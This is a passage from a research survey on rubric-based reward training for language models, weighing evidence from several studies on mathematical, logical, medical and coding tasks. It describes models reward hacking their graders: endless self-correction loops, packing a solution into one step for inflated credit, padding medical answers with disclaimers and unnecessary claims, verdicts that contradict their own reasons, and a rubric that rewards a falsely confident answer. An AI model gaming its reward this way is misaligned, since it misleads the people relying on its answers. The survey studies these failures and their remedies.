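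The soundness figures are much weaker evidence, because they come from one attempt at each of 30 problems. Xie and colleagues excluded one attempt that had no readable reasoning. SRaR got 14 answers right, all with sound reasoning. The single-score model got 12 right, but two of those solutions contained a wrong step. SRaR therefore produced four more sound, correct solutions, partly because it got more answers right. If the two models' correct answers were equally likely to contain a wrong step, both flawed solutions would still come from the single-score model about one time in five.

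In Xie and colleagues' table, neither SRaR nor the untrained model reached a right answer through a wrong step, though the paper says this is true only of SRaR. The untrained model, however, got only four answers right. The comparison also lacks a model trained on final answers, so it can't show whether either rubric method makes reasoning sounder than an outcome reward does.

### Looping and the limits of the fix

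Xie and colleagues regard looping as reward hacking. They argue that a rubric score rewards visible effort, such as rechecking, so the policy learns to correct itself endlessly. In one example, the single-score model wrote almost 31,000 characters on a geometry problem, including 34 revision phrases, and reached its length limit before giving an answer. SRaR solved the same problem in four steps and about 6,600 characters.

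To measure this, they took 32 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems. They counted an attempt as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted at step 1, repeated step headings, or had more than 10% duplicate paragraphs.

By this measure, the untrained model looped most, in 56.8% of attempts, so rubric training can't have created looping, though it may have changed its form. The untrained model used an average of 0.9 self-correction phrases per attempt, while the model trained on a single rubric score used 25.4. That increase fits the reward-hacking explanation, but reinforcement learning on final answers might also have caused it, and the looping table doesn't include a model trained that way. A separate comparison of the 32B models weakly suggests that the rubrics contributed, since both rubric methods led to longer solutions than training on final answers did.

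SRaR reduced looping substantially, and its looping attempts were right 42.5% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the single-score model. But it still self-corrected far more than the untrained model.

Xie and colleagues credit the two-part advantage with removing the incentive to loop. They claim that, because the rubric term stays out of the outcome average, "no rollout can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric" (a rollout is an attempt), but this doesn't follow. Keeping the terms separate stops noisy rubric scores from distorting the outcome part, but the policy trains on the sum of the two, so a higher rubric term still means a higher advantage. When every attempt in a group has the same answer and follows the format, the outcome part is zero and only the rubric term remains. The separation also had little effect on accuracy, since merging the two rewards before assigning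 credit to steps lowered the average only from 72.5% to 72.1%.

Normalisation mattered much more. Without it, accuracy fell to 56.8%, and the policy wrote its whole solution under the heading for step 1, much as policies did to exploit some step-level reward models. This happened because SRaR gives every token in a step that step's total credit. Every token gets 0.2 if a solution is split into four steps that each receive 0.2, but 0.8 if the same solution is written as one long step.

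The normalisation formula doesn't completely remove this incentive. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight packs all four credits into step 1, while the other seven each earn one credit there. The packed attempt's rubric term is +2.65 on every token, which outweighs an outcome advantage of −1. The policy in the full SRaR runs evidently didn't settle on this exploit, since its solutions kept several steps. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could pack several operations into one step, but they expect this to make the credit coarser without inflating it. By their formula, that is true only when every attempt in the group packs its operations this way.

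## Whether rubric training reduces unsound solutions

Xie and colleagues compared the soundness of reasoning under two rubric rewards, but not under an outcome reward. Yuan and colleagues, who built the Rubric Reward Model, compared a rubric reward with an outcome reward in a much larger trial. On their main measure, the share of competition problems that the policy could solve soundly more than doubled. Human labels on a smaller sample support a narrower conclusion, that **the rubric-trained policy produced more sound solutions but about as many false positives**.

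### The main trial

Both policies started as Qwen3-4B-Base and were trained with PPO for 200 steps on the same 9,000 or so problems, with eight attempts per problem. One policy received an outcome reward based on its final answer, and the other received only the Rubric Reward Model's score.

Yuan and colleagues report standard Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts has the right answer. They also report verified Pass@N, which additionally requires Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge the reasoning in that attempt sound. The table shows both measures on AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts per problem. The standard scores come from adding the reported gaps to the verified scores.

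| AIME 2024, N = 1,024 | Outcome reward | Rubric reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Pass@N | 57.9% | 83.9% | +26.0 |
| Verified Pass@N | 26.7% | 62.6% | +35.9 |
| Gap | 31.2 | 21.3 | −9.9 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rubric-trained policy found a sound solution to about 19 of them, compared with 8 for the outcome-trained policy. The gap between right answers and sound solutions narrowed by only about three problems, so most of the gain in sound solutions came with a rise in right answers overall. That rise is impressive in itself, since the rubric reward never compared the policy's answers with an answer key.

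The rubric-trained policy did better on both measures at every N, on all four benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3-8B-Base and tested on all of MATH500 and OlympiadBench instead of samples of 50 problems, and the pattern was the same. They published the work at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, in July 2026, but no independent group seems to have replicated it yet.

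### What 1,024 attempts can show

An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 blind guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. That is higher than the outcome-trained policy's standard score of 57.9%. A right answer among so many attempts is therefore almost no evidence of mathematical ability, and the comparison depends on Gemini's verdicts.

Those verdicts have to be very reliable at this scale. Yuan and colleagues generated 2N attempts to estimate Pass@N, or 2,048 per problem. If they used the standard estimator, a problem with $c$ successful attempts scores

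$$1 - \binom{2N-c}{N} \Big/ \binom{2N}{N}$$

which is the chance that a random half of the attempts includes at least one success. A single success in 2,048 attempts scores 0.5. So if Gemini wrongly passes one solution to a problem that the policy never solves soundly, the problem gets half credit.

A policy with more right answers gives Gemini more chances to pass an unsound solution by mistake. Suppose a policy reaches the right answer to one problem 50 times, always by unsound reasoning, and Gemini misses 1% of unsound solutions at random. The chance that at least one solution passes is then about 40%. This risk affects both policies, and the outcome-trained policy's low verified score suggests that it wasn't overwhelming, but it makes Verified Pass@1024 a fragile measure. The measure also shows only whether a policy can ever produce a sound solution, while someone who asks for one answer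 needs to know how often it does.

The outcome-trained policy may also be a weak baseline at large N. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training on checkable answers can make a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but reduce the number of problems it can solve given many attempts, sometimes to fewer than before training. The paper attributes this to problems where correct attempts are rare, because the policy can become fixed on a wrong approach before training samples a correct one.

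Yuan and colleagues compare the two trained policies with each other, not with the untrained model, so some of the difference could be damage that the outcome reward did and the rubric reward avoided. Rubrics might avoid it because they give partial credit to a promising attempt with a wrong answer. That would be a good reason to use rubrics, but it's a different benefit from making the policy's right answers more rigorous.

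### Which flaws became rarer

Yuan and colleagues also counted how often each kind of flaw appeared in right answers, again using Gemini as the judge.

| Flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 | −22% |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 | +76% |

These are the changes we would want from a grader that penalises missing arguments. Miracle Steps, the most serious flaw, fell the most. The flaw that became more common, an error that doesn't affect the answer, is often harmless. Yuan and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions with more checking, which allow more small slips.

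But the counts leave out every solution to which Gemini gave full rubric marks, because Yuan and colleagues wanted to examine only the flaws that a rubric reward could correct. This makes sense for studying how the reward works, but it's a problem for measuring whether unsound solutions became rarer, since training pushes the policy towards solutions that earn full marks, which the counts exclude.

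If rubric training teaches a policy to hide its flaws from the rubric, the count will miss those flaws. It could then fall even if the number of false positives stayed the same. Suppose, hypothetically, that the outcome-trained and rubric-trained policies each produce 1,000 false positives, and that Gemini gives full marks to 10% of the first policy's and 40% of the second's. The count would fall from 900 to 600.

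### What the human labels support

Gemini supplied the RRM's training scores and also judged the final results, so the policy may simply have learned to write solutions that Gemini scores highly. Human labels can test for that.

The annotators examined four attempts per problem from each of the rubric-trained and outcome-trained policies, so we can use their labels to compare the two directly.

| | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
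|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a human verdict | 403 | 457 |
| Sound, according to humans | 251 (62.3%) | 304 (66.5%) |
| Unsound, according to humans | 152 (37.7%) | 153 (33.5%) |
| Unsound, according to Gemini | 185 (45.9%) | 204 (44.6%) |

Gemini shows no sign of favouring the rubric-trained policy. It accepted 83% of that policy's sound solutions and 84% of the outcome-trained policy's. It wrongly passed only one of the rubric-trained policy's 153 false positives, compared with eight of the outcome-trained policy's 152. This is reassuring, because if the rubric-trained policy had learned to produce flaws that people can see but Gemini misses, Gemini should have passed more of its false positives. However, the annotators could consult search engines and language models, so their labels aren't completely independent of machine judgement.

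According to the labels, rubric training didn't reduce the number of false positives. The rubric-trained policy did produce 53 more sound solutions, an increase of 21%. With about 660 attempts from each policy, the share of sound solutions rose from 38% to 46%.

The share of right answers that were sound rose by 4.2 percentage points because there were more right answers in total. If every solution were an independent observation, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. But each policy tried each problem four times, so the solutions aren't independent and the uncertainty is probably greater.

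The comparison may slightly understate the rubric's benefit. The rubric-trained policy seems to have answered 139 of the problems correctly at least once, compared with 121 for the other policy. The extra problems are probably harder, and unsound reasoning is more common on hard problems. The share of sound solutions may have improved by more than 4.2 points on the problems that both policies could answer, and a fair test would compare the policies on those problems alone.

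These labels are harder to reconcile with the counts of individual flaws. In the human-checked sample, Gemini flagged 204 solutions from the rubric-trained policy and 185 from the other. Yet in the separate count, three of the four kinds of flaw in the table became rarer, and the four together fell by about a third. The two analyses may have used different samples, and one solution can have several flaws, but excluding full-mark solutions would produce this kind of mismatch.

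The rubric may still have changed which flaws occur. A policy that produced as many false positives, but with harmless slips in place of Miracle Steps, would be an improvement. However, human annotators classified flaws by type only for the outcome-trained policy, so the only evidence for the 71% fall in Miracle Steps is Gemini's classification. The annotators could settle the question with little work by classifying the rubric-trained policy's 153 false positives.

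All of these figures also depend on how strict the judge is. On MATH500, Gemini flagged 94 of the two policies' 316 correct answers (30%), and the annotators agreed with only 44 of those flags. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on the same benchmark, again with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge, the answer and the reasoning were almost always both correct or both incorrect. The models tested were different, but so was Gemini's task, which was to compare each solution with a reference solution. Yuan and colleagues instead asked it to look for errors, logical flaws and imprecise points, and described six kinds of flaw, and a judge will find more flaws when it has a list of them to look for.

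### Longer solutions

The rubric-trained policy's solutions grew longer during training. Policies often exploit language-model judges by writing longer answers, which can look thorough whatever their content. Yuan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.24 between a solution's length and its verified correctness, so longer solutions were somewhat less likely to be sound.

A weak or negative correlation between length and soundness doesn't rule out hacking by length, because the policy's reward came from the RRM's score rather than from soundness itself. If the RRM gave extra credit for length, the policy would write longer solutions without making them any sounder, and we'd expect that same correlation.

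Problem difficulty could also produce the correlation. Hard problems need longer solutions, and the policy fails them more often. Suppose its solutions to easy problems run to about 500 tokens and are sound 90% of the time, while its solutions to hard ones run to about 2,000 tokens and are sound 20% of the time. Across all the problems, longer solutions would be unsound more often, even if the RRM gives a higher score to the longer of any two attempts at the same problem.

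The correlation suggests that Gemini's verdicts didn't simply reward length. To test whether the RRM's scores did, one could compare attempts at the same problem that Gemini or a person considers equally sound, and check whether the RRM scores the longer ones higher. One could also track the RRM's score and an outside judgement of soundness throughout training. If the policy is exploiting length, the score should keep rising after soundness has levelled off.

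### Logic with machine-checked steps

In formal logic, a program can check some of the reasoning, so that part of the reward doesn't need a language-model judge. *Rubric as Reward*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, used such checks in a rubric with five criteria. A program can check three of them: whether the answer is right, whether the format is correct, and whether each step is valid (using Z3, an automated logic solver). The other two, whether the solution uses the given premises and whether the reasoning is complete, require judgement.

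The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO under five rewards. They tested the results on 166 hard examples from FOLIO and ProntoQA, two sets of questions about whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises. The best policy, trained on the machine-checkable criteria as separate rubric items, answered 51.8% correctly, 6.6 points more than the baseline. That difference is 11 questions and could plausibly be chance. Separate criteria also worked better than the same checks merged into one score.

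Training improved the reasoning on the criteria that a machine could check but made it worse on the other two, an effect the paper calls an "optimization tax". Policies with nearly the same accuracy had very different scores on the individual criteria, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the decline.

This is close to a direct measurement of reward hacking, because the checked parts of the reasoning improved while other important parts got worse. A solution can consist entirely of valid steps and still leave out the argument, and a completeness criterion should catch that.

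*Logic-Verified GRPO* describes a companion experiment with the same model and the same two sets of questions. The experiment rewarded each attempt in proportion to how many of its steps Z3 verified. This reward and a reward for answers alone each raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Their results differed on questions where the right answer is "unknown", meaning that neither the conclusion nor its opposite follows from the premises.

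The step-checked policy answered 55.6% of these correctly, compared with 41.7% for the baseline and 38.9% for the policy trained on answers alone. According to the paper, checking steps teaches a model to distinguish having a valid proof from having none. This explanation is appealing because a policy that bluffs should do badly on questions where no proof exists. But the percentages match 20, 15 and 14 correct answers out of 36, so the whole effect may be a difference of five or six questions. The measure is also a form of accuracy, so it provides only indirect evidence about the reasoning.

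### Medical reasoning

*FaithMed* offers more data from medicine, where the reasoning is harder to check. Its policies answer questions by alternating between reasoning and searching a collection of medical texts. The rubric is the same for every question. Clinicians helped to design 26 criteria covering five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the conclusion. An automatic procedure then merged overlapping criteria, rewrote those that rarely applied and removed those that nearly every attempt met or nearly every attempt failed, leaving 15.

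During training, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite graded each step against the criteria relevant to it. As in SRaR, each step's advantage was an outcome term plus a rubric term, here weighted at 0.05. The researchers also tried giving a rubric reward to the whole attempt. They ran each version with and without first training the policy to imitate successful attempts by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks.

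| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B, after imitation | 4B, after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| Answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Answers and whole-attempt rubric | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Answers and step-level rubric | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Rewarding the whole attempt barely helped, and it reduced accuracy when the policy had first been trained to imitate a stronger model. The researchers think this is because a whole-attempt reward credits or blames an early search step for how the policy later appraises the evidence. The step-level rubric raised accuracy by 6.8 and 4.7 points over rewarding answers alone, but by only 1.1 and 2.1 points after imitation training. Imitation may therefore teach some of the same behaviour as the rubric.

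The average rubric score rose from 32 to 47 for the smaller model and from 35 to 51 for the larger. The researchers present this as more faithful reasoning, but it's weak evidence because the policy trained on these same 15 criteria and they name no separate judge for the evaluation. The score would rise whether the policy had learned to reason better or just to satisfy the judge. The table of rubric scores also omits the policy trained on answers alone, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from the rubric reward.

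One criterion requires the model to mention a trade-off. Another requires it to visibly correct itself by naming a tempting wrong answer and then rejecting it. The model could learn to fake this correction by first proposing an answer it was never going to choose.

Both belong to the "assess" stage, where the smaller trained policy scored 17.5 and the larger one 19.1. DeepSeek-R1, which they had imitated in some of the other runs, scored 14.6, even though it averaged 74.8% accuracy on the benchmarks, compared with 47.8% and 61.2% for the trained policies. A high score on these criteria evidently doesn't require strong medical reasoning.

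*FaithMed* also includes examples in which the trained policy reasons much better than an untrained one. The researchers selected good responses from the trained policy and poor ones from the untrained policy, so the examples illustrate what the criteria mean but can't show how often the trained policy meets them. The paper therefore provides good evidence about accuracy but very little about reward hacking.

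In the medical-advice trial in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained model's advice covered more of the points on the training rubric but got worse by physicians' separate criteria. A judge with no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers. The trial shows that rubric scores can rise while answers get worse. It graded advice rather than chains of reasoning, so it doesn't show that *FaithMed*'s policies got worse.

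### Judges and coding agents

The clearest controlled comparison outside mathematics comes from training language models to judge other models' answers. A judge picking the better of two answers will be right half the time by guessing, so correct verdicts with bad reasons should be common. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that they were, in contrast to its result on mathematics.

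*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trained such judges with a reward that multiplies a score for the verdict by a score for the reasons behind it. The comparison runs used the same procedure but rewarded only the verdict. Grading the reasons raised average accuracy from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

These figures measure accuracy, but the paper also describes a case of reward hacking. When the reward depended on the reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Multiplying the two scores removes this exploit, since good reasons earn nothing if the verdict is wrong. Yuan and colleagues' policy could have learned a similar exploit, because its reward didn't include a check of the answer either, but its higher standard scores suggest that it didn't.

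The evidence is thinner for coding agents, which edit software over many steps and usually earn reward when the result passes a set of tests. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,815 attempts at 47 real software problems by agents built on eight models. Of the attempts that passed the tests, 10.7% were what the paper calls "Lucky Passes", in which the agent retried blindly, broke things it had already fixed, skipped verification or took steps out of order.

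A Lucky Pass is a looser category than a false positive in mathematics, because a clumsy process can still end in a good repair. *AgentLens* also didn't train any models, so it shows that there is a problem for rubrics to correct, but not whether training with them would correct it.

In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with a rubric. The agents learn from test results and from a second model's feedback on their intermediate steps. The paper lists reward hacking among its motivations, but it emphasises the share of software issues resolved, tokens used and time taken. An agent could improve on all three by finding faster ways to satisfy the tests, so we can't tell from these measures whether the rubric reduced hacking.

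## Two ways to score well without reasoning well

A rubric score can rise without the answers getting better for two reasons. The grader may give credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria and still be poor because the rubric leaves out something important. A better grader should help with the first problem but may do little about the second.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately, using policies that answered open questions in medicine and science. Most of the other evidence in this section also comes from open questions. None of it comes from training a policy to write mathematical solutions, so how much applies there has to be argued from indirect evidence.

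### One policy, two graders

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria, written by language models. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

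The reference grader was a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On the untrained policy's answers, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were in giving credit where it shouldn't have. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4.4%.

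Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 questions per field. They looked at the criteria that the training grader credited at this test but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits rejected by the whole panel}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

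Suppose the grader newly credits four criteria with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. If only two panel members reject it, the rate is zero.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

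By the end of training, most of the new credits that the weak grader gave the policy were wrong. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, did no better. In medicine, their rate of wrong credits also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

GPT-4o-mini's error rates imply that over a third of the credits it gave for medical answers were already wrong before training, so that starting level isn't evidence of hacking. The share of wrong credits can also rise without hacking. If a grader makes random mistakes at a steady rate, they will make up more of the new credits once the policy has learned most of what it can.

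The weak grader's scores rose until the end of training or very close to it, but in medicine the panel's score climbed from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. The later gains in training reward must therefore have come from credit the weak grader gave wrongly. The panel's score still finished well above where it started, so this is reward hacking only in the looser sense that allows for some real improvement.

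The same pattern appeared in an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds, because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if the whole panel rejects it. This claim depends on the panel's unanimous verdicts being right. They compared the panel members with medical and science experts on several thousand verdicts, using the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and their unanimous verdict scored about the same as a single member, which suggests that they share many mistakes.

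The strong training grader scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. Some of the new credits that the panel rejected under that grader (15–28%) may therefore have been correct. The weak grader scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, so its rising rate of rejected credits is much better evidence of exploitation.

### Three errors that graders make

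The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations, then wrote a sentence about why the training grader had gone wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into three kinds of error. The examples in the table are invented to show how each error might look in mathematics.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Solution that wrongly gets credit |
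|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Shows that the expression never exceeds 12, and gives values for which it equals 12 | Proves the bound but never shows that the expression can reach it |
| Inferring unstated content | 34.6% | Explains why x cannot be 0 before dividing by x | Divides by x without comment, and the grader assumes that the writer had ruled out 0 |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | Shows that the sequence is bounded above by 2 | Discusses bounds at length but shows only that every term is positive |

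The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general weaknesses in how language models apply rubrics. The similarity may be partly due to the method, since the same model described every error.

The grader models' most common error was to credit a criterion when the answer met only one part of it, even though the grading prompt explicitly told them to require every part.

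Another remedy is to split compound criteria so that each tests one thing. This works well in the first example, because proving the bound and showing that the expression can reach it are separate achievements. But if we split the criterion "rules out x = 0 and concludes that x = 5 is the only solution", a response that never considers x = 0 can still earn credit for the conclusion. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that partial credit can go to confidently wrong answers in this way, and recommends using the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

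These errors arose naturally, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the policy's behaviour. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds known biases to the grader.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong grader. Three frontier models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. **The same three models, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.** The judges reached a majority verdict both with and without the rubric on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, they chose the trained model when they had the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't. The reverse happened on only eight.

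The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria into types. Presence-based criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms" or "advises the user to consult a doctor", reward an answer for including something and carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which penalise faults such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fitted neither group. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer can go wrong.

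The policy changed as this explanation predicts. It met more of the presence-based criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%), but the share of absence-based criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because a policy can add the same disclaimer to almost any answer. Average answer length nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

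This evidence is correlational. Length, the number of claims and the number of criteria met all rose together during training, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance. They did compare answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, so differences in prompt difficulty don't explain the correlations. Answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of those criteria met (−0.01). The trained policy may just make more claims, each about as likely to be wrong as before.

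The judges' instructions also affect the result. These judges had no rubric for the particular question, but their prompt described the five qualities in the table. It also included instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This is reasonable for medical advice, but it makes a long answer likely to lose.

A later study shows how much such instructions can matter. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same policy on medical questions from the same collection. One of their policies beat the untrained model 20.7% of the time under the judging prompt of Mahmoud and colleagues, and 88.6% of the time under another published prompt. Its answers were almost three times as long as the untrained model's. Ryu and colleagues didn't test the ordinary rubric-trained policy with the second prompt, so we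 don't know whether it would also have won. Human readers would settle the question better than either prompt.

The effect was smaller on HealthBench, where judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts with a clear verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues say this fits HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But that balance can't explain why the judges disliked the trained policy's answers less, because the policy was the same one tested before and these judges didn't see the rubrics. A likelier reason is that its answers were shorter on HealthBench, at about 3,400 characters.

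### Changing the balance

Ryu and colleagues trained a medical policy with an ordinary rubric reward, and its answers beat the untrained model's only 3.1% of the time under the first judging prompt. Having a language model raise the weights of the absence-based criteria increased the win rate only to 8.5%, which suggests that the shortage of penalties was not the whole problem. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one against unnecessary content and one against false claims, gave a win rate of 4.3%.

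What did work was a charge for every wasted sentence. Their reward, FORK, combines two numbers. Recall, $R$, is the ordinary rubric score, the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Precision, $P$, is the share of its sentences that are both true and necessary. A sentence counts as necessary if it contributes enough to the rubric's criteria, and sentences that repeat the same point share the credit for it. In its basic form, the reward is

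$$r = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, six of them true and necessary, and a rubric score of 0.40. The policy then adds ten more sentences, only one of which is true and necessary, and that one raises the rubric score to 0.45. An ordinary rubric reward would increase, but under FORK, precision falls from 0.60 to 0.35 and the reward drops from 0.48 to 0.39.

The policy trained this way won 68.0% of comparisons with the untrained model. Its answers averaged 3,533 characters, compared with 9,195 under the ordinary reward, and its rubric score was only slightly lower (32.5% against 35.7%). FORK rewards accuracy and economy, which are also criteria in the judging prompt, so some of its success is unsurprising. But the policy also won 84.8% of comparisons under the second prompt.

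The failure of heavier penalties suggests that the proposed cause needs revising. If the rubric penalises only a few listed faults, most padding goes unpenalised, however heavily those faults are weighted. The problem seems to lie less in the balance of weights than in the policy's ability to keep adding text for possible credit without penalty.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

The panel is too expensive for many developers to consult throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of trouble in the policy's own probabilities. They call this sign the self-internalisation gap.

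At each test, they show the policy a question together with its rubric and sample ten answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view and with the question alone. The gap is

$$\Delta = \overline{\ell_{\text{question}} - \ell_{\text{question + rubric}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token and the bar means an average over all the sampled answers. The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. If the two log-probabilities are −0.8 and −0.5, the gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. As the gap approaches zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

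The method needs the rubric-guided answers to be good, and they were. On medical questions, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice what any weak-grader policy reached without it. This is expected because many criteria state the facts an answer should include.

In all four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak graders, the gap levelled off or reversed midway through training. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the training reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it. A developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop training.

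The benefit would have been small, however. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the gap's peak would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward. The signal would be more useful in a run where quality collapses than in these runs, where quality mostly levelled off.

It also can't detect when the rubric leaves something out. It compares the policy with a version of itself that follows the rubric, so the measure improves as the policy learns to produce whatever the rubric rewards. In the strong-grader medical run, the difference between the two kept shrinking until the end, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the trained one.

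### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can also fail by giving full marks too easily. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors among the highest-scoring answers do the most damage in training. It starts from the standard formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The trained policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the answer's measured reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

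If the original model's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average true quality after training is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with measured reward $u$. The exponential gives high-scoring answers enormous weight. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the top tenth of answers makes up 63% of what the trained policy writes, and the bottom half makes up less than 1%. The grader can misrank the bottom half with little effect, but training magnifies its errors at the top.

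Because the formula weights answers by measured reward, giving a bad answer full marks does at least as much harm as failing to tell an excellent answer from a good one. The Rubric Reward Model may well have this problem, since it seems to give full marks to some unsound solutions.

Zhang and colleagues refine a rubric by giving GPT-4.1 two strong answers and asking it to add or sharpen criteria that separate them. In one example, the question describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Both answers correctly diagnose a blood clot behind the eye and score 18 out of 20. Among other changes, the refined rubric adds a criterion for saying that the patient urgently needs a scan, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

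The researchers tested how often the rubrics picked the better of two strong answers, as judged by GPT-4.1. Accuracy rose from 40.3% with the original rubrics to 49.2% with rubrics revised after comparing four pairs of strong answers, or 47.9% when the pairs came from a more varied set of models. These figures count ties as errors, so a score below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing.

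Better rubrics also improved training. In medicine, a policy trained on the original rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger model, and one trained on the refined, varied rubrics won 34.4%. In longer runs, the refined rubrics delayed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, though scores on HealthBench also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

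This remedy could worsen the problem of missing penalties. A response meets a criterion for mentioning a scan just by mentioning it. Comparing good answers tends to reveal what the better one includes, so repeated refinement could give the policy a longer list of things to add. Zhang and colleagues are right to seek finer distinctions among the top answers, but those distinctions should include faults.

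### Rubrics for tasks that cannot be done

Some rubrics reward a false answer because the question has no honest answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks that press for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. The right response is to explain what evidence is missing.

One task asks for a single, definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence includes no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gives 20 of 100 points for answering 0.0% on prevention, on the grounds that no trial exists, and 15 for expressing no uncertainty. An answer written to exploit this rubric scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no such probability scored 36.

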